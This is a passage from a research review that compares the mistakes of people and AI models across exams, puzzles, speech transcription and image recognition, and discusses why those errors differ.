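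Models also agreed with one another more than with students about which questions were hard, and they generally rated the exams as easier than students did. This doesn't show that the models missed the same questions, because it compares their estimates of difficulty, not their answers. Those estimates were a poor guide even to a model's own mistakes. Given one question that a model got wrong and one that it got right, the model had rated the one it missed as harder only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

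The low correlation on the medical exam is partly a ceiling effect. On three quarters of the questions, at most two of the 21 models were wrong. How most questions rank in difficulty for the models therefore depends on whether zero, one or two models, probably the weakest, got them wrong. The questions that students found hard were also only slightly harder for the models. Of the hardest third for students, 70% were solved by nearly all the models, compared with 76% of the whole exam. On SAT maths, the figures were 32% and 55%, so the questions that troubled students were clearly harder for models as well.

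Telling a model to answer as a weak student barely helped, and usually changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, had more success by listing the skills that a simulated student had or lacked. They used 15 fraction problems that 536 middle-school students had answered, and five skills, such as borrowing from the whole number. The strongest case was Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning on. When it predicted a typical student's answers, the rank correlation between how hard the problems were for the model and for the students was 0.24. The correlation rose to 0.86 when each simulated student had a random set of skills, and to 0.90 when the mix of skills matched the real students'.

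This is the best result from eight model configurations, on only 15 questions. The skills also came from an expert analysis of the same test, so their descriptions included much of what makes the problems hard. A model with enough information can imitate a human order of difficulty, but it may not find the same problems hard when it answers normally.

### Easy for people, hard for models

In these exams, the models rarely got questions wrong that students found easy. The share of the easiest third of questions that most of the 21 models got wrong was between 0% and 1.3%, depending on the exam. Spelling puzzles provide more striking examples of models failing questions that people find easy.

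Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, used 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*. The player gets seven letters and makes as many words as possible, always including one particular letter. The researchers compared the share of 10,000 players who had found each of the 2,710 answers with the answers that seven models missed across 39 configurations with different amounts of reasoning.

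The rank correlation was between 0.28 and 0.36 for the five Qwen3 models, 0.41 for GPT-5-mini and 0.42 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Models missed some very ordinary words. About 91% of players found "data", but 94% of the model configurations missed it, and the results for "papa" and "ammo" were similar. Thirty of the 39 configurations were Qwen3 models, which found far fewer words overall. But even if all 30 missed "data" every time, most of the other nine must have missed it too.

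A model writes one list and then stops, so missing a word in this game isn't quite the same as getting a question wrong. The best Qwen3 configuration found only about 13 of an average of 47 valid words per puzzle, and it may have missed many words that it would have recognised. The players could also use hints, including a list of how many remaining words begin with each pair of letters. Both differences make the comparison harder to interpret, although neither explains why models would leave out "data" in particular.

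Children and models also differ in which kinds of question they find easy. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany with 22 models that can process both images and text. The children and models answered the same questions in six kinds of test: maths, vocabulary, sentence understanding, visual patterns, rotating shapes in the mind, and understanding what other people believe and feel. Each model answered the questions at least ten times.

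Across the six tests, the larger models tended to do badly on the same tests as the children. Within a single test, the correlation between how hard children and models found each question was mostly positive but small, and only slightly higher for larger models. In maths, for example, children had trouble with multiplication and fractions, while the models did worst on questions that involved counting objects in a picture. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate than three-dimensional ones, but models found the three-dimensional ones easier. The rotation result is weak evidence, though, because all the models were close to guessing on that test.

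*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 published results from models that graded children's short written answers. It measured how hard each question was to grade by how closely human graders agreed with one another. This difficulty had no detectable effect on how well the models' grades matched people's (estimated coefficient 0.00, 95% interval −0.27 to 0.28).

Hardy takes this as evidence that human difficulty doesn't explain model difficulty, but the evidence is weak because the 890 results cover only ten questions. The interval is wide enough to include −0.21, the coefficient that the same analysis found for reading questions, which models graded less reliably than science questions.

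### Hard for both

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) reports the closest match. Abductive reasoning means finding the best explanation for something. Each of the 160 items gives the beginning and end of a short story, and the person or model chooses which of two events better explains what happened in between. One story begins with Alec working at a renaissance fair and ends with the performers having to pretend that something was part of the act. The right answer is that his phone rang during a performance.

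The 120 participants each answered 40 items, so every item had about 30 human answers, of which 78.8% were right on average. Eight models answered all the items. The share of people who got an item right had a correlation of 0.67 with the share of models that did, after controlling for item length. People were right 84.6% of the time on items that at least three quarters of the models got right, and 48.7% of the time on items that at least three quarters of the models got wrong.

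On the items that most models failed, people did no better than the 50% they would get by guessing. Some of these items may be hard, but others may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key, which would raise the correlation. The items' creators increased this risk by using BERT, an earlier language model, to select the pairs of explanations that were hardest to tell apart, because a pair with a faulty answer is likely to pass that filter.

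Arthur also compared the time people spent on each item with the length of the working that models wrote before answering. Even after removing the effect of the item's length, models wrote more on the items that people took longer over. The correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for the seven reasoning models and was 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. GPT-OSS-120B matched people most closely. The length of its working accounted for about 35% of the variation in people's times that any model could explain, given how noisy the times are.

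### Extra reasoning on a national maths exam

The largest set of human data comes from Korea's college entrance exam, which about half a million students take each year. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) contains 664 maths questions from 2014 to 2025, and for 339 of them it gives the share of students who answered wrongly. These error rates come from EBSi, a public broadcaster's education site, which gathers answers from a large share of the students after each exam. EBSi publishes error rates only for questions worth three or four points, so the easiest questions are missing from the 339.

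The researchers asked models for just the answer, and then gave them room to reason. This made a huge difference to accuracy. GPT-5.1 went from 8.8% to 93.2%, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 13.3% to 87.6%. To see which questions the models still missed, the researchers fitted a straight line to each model's results:

model's error rate = intercept + slope × students' error rate

If the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0, the model on average misses each question as often as students do. If the slope is 1 and the intercept is positive, the model makes more mistakes than students but still does worse on the questions they find harder. If the slope is 0, the model's error rate doesn't rise with students' error rate.

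Here is an invented example with five questions, where the model answers each one ten times with reasoning and ten times without.

| Question | Students wrong | Model wrong, answer only | Model wrong, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 0% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| D | 70% | 80% | 10% |
| E | 90% | 100% | 30% |
| Average | 50% | 60% | 10% |

To find the slope, take each question's distance from the average for students and for the model, multiply the two distances, and add up the results. Then divide by the sum of the squared distances for students. Without reasoning, this gives

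slope = (1,600 + 200 + 0 + 400 + 1,600) / (1,600 + 400 + 0 + 400 + 1,600) = 3,800 / 4,000 = 0.95

The line passes through the two averages, so the intercept is 60 − 0.95 × 50 = 12.5. The model misses more questions than students do, but in nearly the same pattern. With reasoning, the slope is 1,400 / 4,000 = 0.35 and the intercept is 10 − 0.35 × 50 = −7.5. An error rate can't be negative, so the negative intercept only means that a straight line fits badly when a model gets all the easy questions right.

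The slope fell from 0.95 to 0.35, but the rank correlation barely changed, from 0.97 to 0.95, and the model still makes most of its mistakes on the questions that students find hardest. A low slope can therefore result from a model making few mistakes, and isn't enough to show that those mistakes fall on unusual questions.

Park and colleagues found that reasoning had opposite effects on the slopes of weak and strong models.

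| Model | Slope, answer only | Slope, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| HCX-Seed-Omni-8B | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.74 | 0.14 |

The three small models at the top miss most questions, easy or hard, when they have to answer immediately. With reasoning, they solve more of the easy ones, so their pattern of mistakes becomes more like students'. The two strong models already have a fairly human pattern without reasoning. With it, they also solve most of the hard questions, so their error rates fall below students' at every level of difficulty.

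The slopes are more trustworthy than the published intercepts, at least some of which must be wrong. For example, Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning has a slope of 0.01 and an intercept of −3.8, which would give it a negative error rate on every question. A fitted line has to match the model's average error rate, which can't be negative.

Across all the models, students' error rates accounted for 27% of the variation in models' accuracy from question to question when the models answered without reasoning, and 18% when they used reasoning. These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.52 and 0.42 between students' and models' error rates. The number of points examiners assigned to each question accounted for less of the variation, 15% without reasoning and 5% with it.

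Park and colleagues also propose a score for where reasoning helps, called Difficulty-aligned Reasoning Gain (DRG). It is based on the share of questions on which a model's error rate is higher than students'. DRG is the drop in this share due to reasoning on questions that at least 76% of students miss, minus the drop on questions that at most half of them miss. For example, if reasoning cuts the share from 90% to 30% on the harder questions and from 80% to 40% on the easier ones, DRG is 60 − 40 = 20 points. By this measure, reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 more on the harder questions (+24) and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more on the easier ones (−4), though the two models had similar accuracy.

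The sign of DRG is easy to misread. Under the formula, a positive score means reasoning closed more of the gap with students on hard questions than on easy ones. But the paper's opening illustration shows a score of +18 for a model that fails where students also fail, which would normally be negative under the formula.

Extended reasoning occasionally made a model do worse. On one 2019 question, which 38% of students missed, GPT-OSS-120B was right without extended reasoning but wrong in all five attempts with it, after writing thousands of words or symbols each time. Among the 204 questions that fewer than 60% of students missed, the researchers found only two to four such cases for each of four models. Reasoning helped more on the hardest questions. Of the 23 that at least 93% of students missed, Qwen3-VL-32B solved none without reasoning and nine with it.

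### Why the studies disagree

The five studies below compare how hard people and models find the same questions, but they differ in almost every other respect.

| Study | Questions | People | Models | Correlation between people's and models' difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 4,183 exam questions | Over 300 per question on the medical exam | 21, pooled | 0.13 to 0.39, depending on the exam |
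| Tuck and Verma | 2,710 puzzle answers | 10,000 per puzzle | 7, one at a time | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Tan and colleagues | Six children's tests | 1,547 children in total | 22, one at a time | Mostly small and positive within each test |
| Arthur | 160 short stories | About 30 per story | 8, pooled | 0.67 |
| Park and colleagues | 339 maths questions | Hundreds of thousands per exam | All models, pooled | About 0.52 without reasoning, 0.42 with it |

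Pooling the models makes the estimates of question difficulty less noisy. In the study of short stories, the correlation with people's accuracy was 0.53 for DeepSeek-R1 alone and 0.67 for the eight models together. Pooling can't fully explain the stronger correlation for short stories, since the correlations for the student exams were much lower even with 21 models pooled.

The strength of the models matters more. A correlation can only be calculated if models get some questions wrong, and strong models may get very few wrong. Two models in the children's study, GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every maths question right, so no correlation could be calculated for them. On the Korean exam, the correlation was lower when the models used reasoning and made fewer mistakes. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by He-Yueya and colleagues in which smaller models sometimes matched people better than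 larger ones. On the spelling puzzles, by contrast, the correlations were highest for the models that found the most words, but even those models missed many answers.

The task also matters. People and models can both be unsure which of two explanations fits a story better, but a medical question that is hard for a student because it depends on an obscure fact may be easy for a model trained on the textbook. The effect of the task can't be separated from the strength of the models here, because no study gave all of these tests to the same models and people.

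A model may have seen the questions and answers during training, which would make even questions that people find hard easy for it, and so would usually weaken the correlation. Arthur argues that the models' human-like mistakes count against simple memorisation, but accepts that the models may still have seen the stories. The Korean exam offers a better check, because GPT-5's training data ended around September 2024, two months before the 2025 exam. Neither its accuracy nor that of two other models dropped on that exam. However, this check covers only one year's questions, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that models could have memorised worked solutions to older ones.

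Noise in the human data also lowers correlations. The short-story study had only about 30 people per story, so noise would make its correlation too low and can't explain why it found the closest match. The faulty answer keys discussed above might explain it, because they affect both people and models.

The Korean figures are an imperfect measure of difficulty, even though chance variation is tiny when hundreds of thousands of students answer. Different groups of students took different versions of the exam, so a 50% error rate on one version may not mean the same as 50% on another. Students also had five options to choose from on 203 of the 339 questions, while the models had to write the answer without seeing any. The pattern was similar on the 136 questions where students had no options either, so the difference in format probably isn't the main reason for the gap. Leaving out the easiest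 questions may also have lowered the correlation, because students and models probably both get these right most often.

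## Do people and language models give the same wrong answers?

When a language model gets a multiple-choice question wrong, it often picks the wrong option that students chose most often. Models and people also fall for some of the same bad arguments, because both tend to accept an argument if its conclusion sounds true. On puzzles with open answers, their mistakes are broadly similar but differ in the details.

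### Popular wrong options

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, used 3,202 exam questions with four options each. At least 50 students had answered each question, and on average 60.5% of them were right. The researchers tested models from the Llama and Qwen families and scored each mistake by how popular the model's wrong option was with students:

score = share of students who chose the model's option / share who chose the most popular wrong option

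In the paper's example, 30% of students choose wrong option B, 20% choose C and 15% choose D. A model that answers C scores 20/30, or about 0.67, and a model that answers B scores 1.

The score is hard to interpret without a baseline. In this example, a model that picked one of the three wrong options at random would average 0.72. A student who got the question wrong would average only 0.78, because students are split between the wrong options. The paper doesn't give either baseline for its own questions, but judging from its figures, random picking would score about 0.6.

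| Model | Accuracy | Mistakes that match students' most popular wrong option | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 44% | 51.6% | 0.76 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 59% | 54.2% | 0.78 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 77% | 54.2% | 0.78 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 86% | 59.3% | 0.78 |
| *Random choice of wrong option* | | 33.3% | about 0.6 |

The Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters was about as accurate as the students, and over half of its mistakes matched the students' most common wrong answer. The largest Qwen model made far fewer mistakes, but these matched the students' most common wrong answer only slightly more often.

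These results come from showing the model all four options and asking for a letter. When the researchers instead showed only the question and measured the probability the model gave to the text of each option, only 39% to 44% of mistakes matched the most popular wrong option, and the scores fell to between 0.65 and 0.69. Much of the match may come from how the options compare with one another, rather than from models and students misunderstanding the subject in the same way.

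### Believable conclusions

Many people accept the invalid argument that if all students read, and some people who read also write essays, then some students write essays. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the essay writers might all be non-students. People are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form when its conclusion is that some students are professors. Psychologists call this a content effect, because the subject of the argument affects how people judge its logic.

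In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave people and five models, including GPT-3.5, new logical arguments with believable or unbelievable conclusions. People and all five models were more accurate when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid arguments had unbelievable ones. People and models both erred mostly by accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Even among arguments of the same type, models tended to misjudge the same ones as people.

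This shows that the same arguments mislead people and models, but it can't show whether they would choose the same wrong answer from several, because the only options were "valid" and "invalid".

The content effect also appeared in the Wason selection task, where people see four cards and choose which to turn over to test a rule. If the rule is that every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other, and the cards show D, F, 3 and 7, the right choice is D and 7, but many people choose D and 3. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. In the new experiment, people and three of the five models did significantly better with realistic rules, and the other two models showed a weaker effect. The models were generally more accurate than people on this task, so people and models can share a content effect even when their accuracy differs.

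On a simpler task, comparing the sizes of two things, people and models both got most questions right, and neither showed a detectable effect on accuracy. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that later research extended the finding to other forms of logic.

### Wrong grids

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Since the answer is a whole grid, many different wrong answers are possible.

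*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) collected answers from 1,729 people on 800 of these puzzles and compared their mistakes with those of two systems, built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that solved fewer puzzles than people did. About 30% of people's wrong grids had the wrong height or width, compared with 8% to 10% for the systems. People's wrong answers were copies of a grid in the puzzle 9% to 10% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% for the systems.

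When wrong grids were the right size, those from people and from both systems differed from the correct answer by about 19% of the grid. Human and machine mistakes differed from each other by about 25%, which the researchers take as clear evidence that the errors are substantially different. The evidence is weaker than that, because they didn't measure how much one person's mistakes differ from another's. Two 100-cell grids with 19 wrong cells each differ in no cells if the mistakes are identical and in 38 if they have no wrong cell in common, so a difference of 25 is between these extremes.

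People and models may also reach the same right answer by different rules. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave people and models ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles, and asked for the rule as well as the answer grid. OpenAI's o3 model got 75.6% of the grids right and people got 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the idea the puzzle was designed to test, compared with about 7% of people's.

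In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right colour, but its rule was to take the colours that appear least often and pick the one with the second-smallest code number. This rule fits the examples, but it would fail if the colours were numbered differently.

The gap between 27% and 7% is less certain than it looks. The researchers couldn't classify the rules behind roughly 19% of people's right answers. If all of those rules had missed the intended idea, which is unlikely, the human figure would be about 26%. People also saw the puzzles as pictures, while o3 received them as grids of numbers, so only o3 could base a rule on the code numbers.

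### Rules rebuilt from mistakes

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tried to work out the rule behind a wrong answer from the answer itself, because people and models can't always explain their mistakes accurately. They used the 2024 collection of human answers to ARC puzzles. For each puzzle, they started with a short program that solves it correctly and used a language model to generate changes to a few lines that might produce a particular wrong grid. They ran each changed program and kept it only if its output matched the wrong grid, allowing up to two mismatched cells in larger grids.

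In one puzzle, the solver has to colour the least common shape red and all the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matches the output of a program that colours the rightmost shape red. This simpler rule works for the first two examples but not for the third.

After the researchers removed copied grids and likely misclicks, the method reproduced 49% of people's remaining wrong answers. On the 400 puzzles with hand-written solutions, the programs that produced the wrong answers were on average 19.1% shorter than the correct programs. Some of this difference comes from the method, which can replace or remove lines but can't make a program longer. When the researchers ran it on correct answers, the programs were 5.2% shorter, so they attribute the other 14 or so percentage points to people's mistakes.

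The researchers also tested two models on the same 400 puzzles, running one model at three levels of reasoning effort. People solved 59.9% on their first attempt.

| Model | Accuracy | Mistakes reproduced | Extra shortening (percentage points) | Human–machine classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 29.3 | 0.68–0.77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 23.3 | 0.68–0.77 |
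| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 18.6 | 0.57–0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 11.9 | 0.58–0.61 |

Models' mistakes also tend to be simplified versions of the right rule, and the weakest configurations simplify the most. The most common type of mistake for both people and models was using the wrong feature of the puzzle to decide something, such as position instead of how common a shape is. This accounted for 45% of people's reproduced mistakes and between 43% and 64% of the models'.

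These findings cover only mistakes that are a few edits away from the right program. Mistakes in which a person added an unnecessary step or followed an unrelated rule would often be missing from the data. The results therefore support the claim that many mistakes are simplifications more strongly than the claim that most are.

The last column of the table shows how well a classifier could tell human mistakes from machine ones. The classifier used counts of the operations that each rebuilt program added to or removed from the right program. The score is the chance that, given one human and one model mistake on the same puzzle, the classifier rates the model's as more machine-like. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect classifier would score 1. For people against all the models together, the score was 0.65 to 0.69, depending on the type of classifier.

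The classifier could more easily tell models from people when the models were less accurate than people, but it was not reliably better than guessing for the two more accurate configurations. These comparisons use only 56 puzzles, on which people and every configuration made at least one mistake that the method could reproduce. The stronger configurations made few mistakes on these puzzles, so a real difference could easily go undetected. Some differences were consistent. Models added arithmetic, such as doubling a number, in 10% to 16% of their mistakes, compared with about 5% for people. People more often left out a single drawing or colouring step.

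People and models can make similar types of mistake but fail on different puzzles. The rank correlation between their success rates across puzzles was only 0.30 to 0.34.

### Human and machine transcripts

Speech recognition provides an older comparison with nearly equal error rates. Microsoft researchers reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) that their system transcribed telephone calls about as accurately as professional transcribers. Stolcke and Droppo (2017) then compared the two sets of mistakes in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*. On calls between strangers, the word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) was 5.8% for the system and 5.9% for people. On calls between friends and family, it was 11.0% for the system and 11.3% for people.

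Speakers who were hard for people to transcribe also tended to be hard for the system, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.73 on the two sets of calls. Both made their most frequent mistakes on short words such as "I", "and" and "it". This is weaker evidence of similarity, because these words are among the most common in speech and any transcriber has many chances to get them wrong.

People and the system differed most clearly in how often they mistook "uh", which speakers use to show they want to continue, for "uh-huh", which listeners use to encourage the other person to go on. The system wrote a word like "uh-huh" for one like "uh" 74 times, while people did so 9 times. In the 2016 paper, people also left out more words than the system but substituted fewer.

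Stolcke and Droppo showed conference attendees the correct transcript beside the human and machine versions and asked which version a human had made. The attendees were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing.

Whether the error rates were equal depended on who transcribed the calls. A team at IBM used several transcribers and more rounds of checking, and measured human error rates of 5.1% and 6.8% on the same calls. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) analysed human mistakes over 1.3 million words, and warns that the earlier comparisons had too little data to show reliably which words cause the most mistakes.

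### Sorting mistakes into types

Each of these studies used categories suited to its own task. *Mistakes as Epistemic Signatures* explores a typology that would apply to mistakes by any person, animal or AI system in any subject. Such a typology could show differences that error consistency misses, but only if each label means the same thing for people, animals and AI systems.

*The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) sorted the wrong answers that three models and one person gave on 200 Dutch word puzzles. Each puzzle has three clues to one word. For example, the clues might describe a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a lawyer, and the answer is "advocaat".

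| Wrong answer | Person | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fietje 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 47 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| Fits two clues | 16 | 16 | 13 | 35 |
| Fits one clue | 15 | 7 | 3 | 90 |
| Fits no clue, or repeats one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| Another form of the right word | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Valid alternative the key had missed | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 79 | 47 | 28 | 188 |

The person often left the answer blank because nothing seemed good enough. The models gave no answer when they reached their reasoning limit, usually after repeatedly considering the same candidates. Both are counted as "no answer". Accuracy also ranged from 7% for Fietje 2, a small Dutch model, to 89% for Sol. GPT-4.1 scored 59%, close to this person's 61%, but the researchers didn't classify its mistakes.

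The same wrong answer can also have more than one explanation. In one ARC puzzle, the solver must turn single cells into three-by-three squares of a new colour. If the centre keeps its old colour, the solver may have recoloured only the background or forgotten to fill in the middle. These are different types of mistake in the 2026 study.

LeGris and colleagues tested how accurately a language model labels types of mistakes by creating 148 artificial mistakes whose types they knew. The model was right 85% of the time when it saw the program behind the mistake. When the method had to rebuild the program from the wrong grid, accuracy fell to between 65% and 76%, depending on how many edits the method could make. Labels for real human mistakes may be less accurate, because those mistakes needed about three edits on average, while most of the artificial ones needed only a one-line change. The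 model's repeated labels for the same program agreed about 95% of the time, so its labels can be consistent without being correct.

People also disagree about which category a rule belongs in. Four of Beger and colleagues' researchers independently sorted 192 rules for ConceptARC puzzles, and any two of them agreed on about 85% (a Cohen's kappa of 0.70). This agreement is high enough to detect a large gap between people and models, but not a difference of a few points. When the researchers ran each model three times on the same puzzles, its rule fell into the same category all three times for only about 55% of the puzzles.

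## Why do people and models make different mistakes?

Researchers can test why people and models make different mistakes by changing one thing, such as the training pictures or the time people have to look, and seeing whether the mistakes change. This works better than comparing existing models, which differ in too many ways at once to isolate a cause. Such experiments show that training data can make an image-recognition model rely on texture instead of shape, and that people lose much of their advantage on difficult images when they can only look briefly. Neither training data nor viewing time explains the whole difference.

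### Textures and other shortcuts

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) introduced the pictures with conflicting shape and texture that the later studies of error consistency reused. In its first tests, four convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet were much worse than people at recognising silhouettes and line drawings, which have no texture. The networks might have done badly because they had not been trained on such pictures, so the researchers needed a test with more natural-looking images.

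Researchers chose pictures of objects, and separate pictures of textures such as elephant skin, that all four neural networks recognised. A program then combined them, for example by giving a cat the skin of an elephant. Ten people picked a category for each combined picture after being told there was no right answer. The shape bias is the share of answers that matched the shape, out of those that matched either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

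One explanation is that texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's overall shape, still had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of the photographs. An ordinary ResNet-50 did so for 93%.

The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer identified the object. The network limited to small patches got only 10% right, compared with 79% for ResNet-50. Training on the repainted pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The network's design hadn't changed, so its earlier reliance on texture must have come from the training data. This is one of the best established of the proposed causes.

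Researchers call this shortcut learning. A model learns a cue that gives the right answer in training, and training doesn't push it to learn anything more, so it fails when the cue and the object no longer appear together. Backgrounds can be shortcuts too, which is why the models in the cut-and-paste experiment sometimes named an object that wasn't in the picture.

But the strength of models' texture preference depends on the test. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) removed the background texture from pictures whose shape and texture conflict, and every model it tested then had a strong shape bias. When the shapes were shrunk to a fifth of their original size, the bias was between 90% and 100%. In that comparison, the matching shapes were in exactly the same position, which may have made them easy to match.

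### Does relying on shape make mistakes more human?

Geirhos and colleagues (2020) list the shape bias of four networks next to each network's error consistency (κ) with people on the conflicting pictures. The error consistency between people was 0.331.

| Shape bias | κ with people |
|---|---|
| 20.5% | 0.066 |
| 21.4% | 0.068 |
| 34.7% | 0.098 |
| 81.4% | 0.195 |

The second row matches the standard ResNet-50, and the last matches the network trained only on repainted pictures. That network's mistakes became more human-like, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76% to 60%.

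The other two rows are probably the networks that learned from both ordinary and repainted pictures. One was 75% accurate, and the other, which had extra training on ordinary photographs at the end, was 77% accurate. If so, κ rose little or not at all for the networks that kept their accuracy.

Unequal accuracy limits how high κ can go, which also explains part of the rise to 0.195. A network that names the shape more often can reach a higher κ, whether or not it makes mistakes on the same pictures as people.

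*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) found that further training on altered images increased a ResNet's shape bias but significantly lowered its κ with people. The same training increased a vision transformer's shape bias without significantly changing its κ. Relying more on shape is therefore not enough to make a network's mistakes more like people's. Shape bias also leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture, so a network can have a high shape bias while getting most pictures wrong.

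On the conflicting pictures, models that learn from both pictures and text make mistakes somewhat more like people's than ImageNet-trained models do, according to *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024). But the two kinds of model differ in both design and training data, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

### Likely and unlikely answers

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in text from the internet. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues that this training should affect their answers even on tasks where the likelihood of a phrase is irrelevant. It predicts that a model will do better when the right answer is a likely sequence of words and, to a lesser extent, when the question is. By the same logic, a rare version of a task should be harder than a common one, even if both need the same steps.

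A shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, is a good way to test whether a model makes more mistakes when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text. Decoding "the dog is asleep" takes the same steps as decoding those words in a random order. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, on such ciphers. o1 was right 92% of the time when the answers were the most likely text and 47% when they were the least likely.

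o1 also did worse on unlikely answers when it decoded Pig Latin, reversed lists of words and swapped certain words with their neighbours. It generally used more reasoning on those answers. It often did better than earlier models, so reasoning seems to have reduced this weakness without removing it.

These tests changed how likely the answer was while keeping the task the same, so they are good evidence that likelihood affects o1's accuracy. They didn't change how the model was trained, so it is plausible but unproven that next-word prediction causes the effect. It's unclear how much this separates models from people, since someone decoding a cipher can also guess the rest of a likely sentence. o1 dates from 2024, so the effect may be smaller in current models.

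### Detail that people can't see

Image models can also use fine detail that people miss at a glance. The evidence for this began with Imagen, an image generator that researchers adapted to recognise images. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) measured its shape bias at 99%, as high as people's. Imagen's κ with people on the 2021 benchmark of altered images was 0.31, a record at the time.

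One suggested cause was that Imagen learned to generate images instead of only labelling them. Another was the visual noise in its training. Adding such noise to a ResNet-50's training raised its shape bias from 21% to 78%, although the researchers also added the noise to the test images.

Wolff and colleagues noticed a simpler difference. Imagen shrinks every image to 64 by 64 pixels and so loses fine detail. When they shrank the images in the same way for an ordinary OpenCLIP model, its κ with people rose from 0.28 to 0.35 and its accuracy fell from 78% to 75%. Blurring the images worked slightly better, and it raised κ for most of the other models they tried. A model therefore does not need to learn to generate images to make human-like mistakes.

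Human vision also loses fine detail, first in the eye and then in the early stages of processing, and the loss is greater when an image appears only briefly. Wolff and colleagues built a filter from measurements of how well people detect patterns of different fineness shown for 200 milliseconds. It gave a κ of 0.365, about the same as the best blur. They also used a computer search to find the filter that maximised κ. That filter also mostly removed fine detail, and it gave a κ of 0.38, which is probably slightly too high because they used the same images to find and test the filter.

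Closer accuracy doesn't explain all of the gain in κ. Imagen and the blurred OpenCLIP model had almost the same average accuracy (71% and 72%), but κ was 0.31 for Imagen and 0.37 for the blurred OpenCLIP model. So fine detail is a fairly well-supported cause of the differences in tests with brief viewing. As the blur got stronger, shape bias kept rising but κ peaked and then fell, which is more evidence that shape bias and κ measure different things.

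### People with less time to look

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) varied how long people could look at rendered images of 51 objects. Each object appeared without a background, both upright and rotated into unusual poses. For each image, the person or model chose between the right name and a wrong name that EfficientNet, an image-recognition network, had rated as likely.

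Twelve people saw each image for 40 milliseconds, and another twelve saw it for 150 milliseconds. Flickering noise followed each image to interrupt further processing. All 24 people then answered again with no time limit. The table shows their average accuracy. Guessing would score 50%.

| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
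| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image-recognition networks | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The objects and questions were the same in each condition, so the shorter viewing time caused most or all of the drop. At 40 milliseconds, people were about as accurate as the five networks on rotated objects.

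People and the networks still made different mistakes. The five networks averaged 80% on the poses that EfficientNet had recognised and 54% on those it had missed, while people did about equally well on both. κ was also significantly higher between networks than between networks and people who saw the images for 40 milliseconds. This comparison probably overstates how alike the networks are, since the researchers chose nearly half of the rotated images because one network had failed on them.

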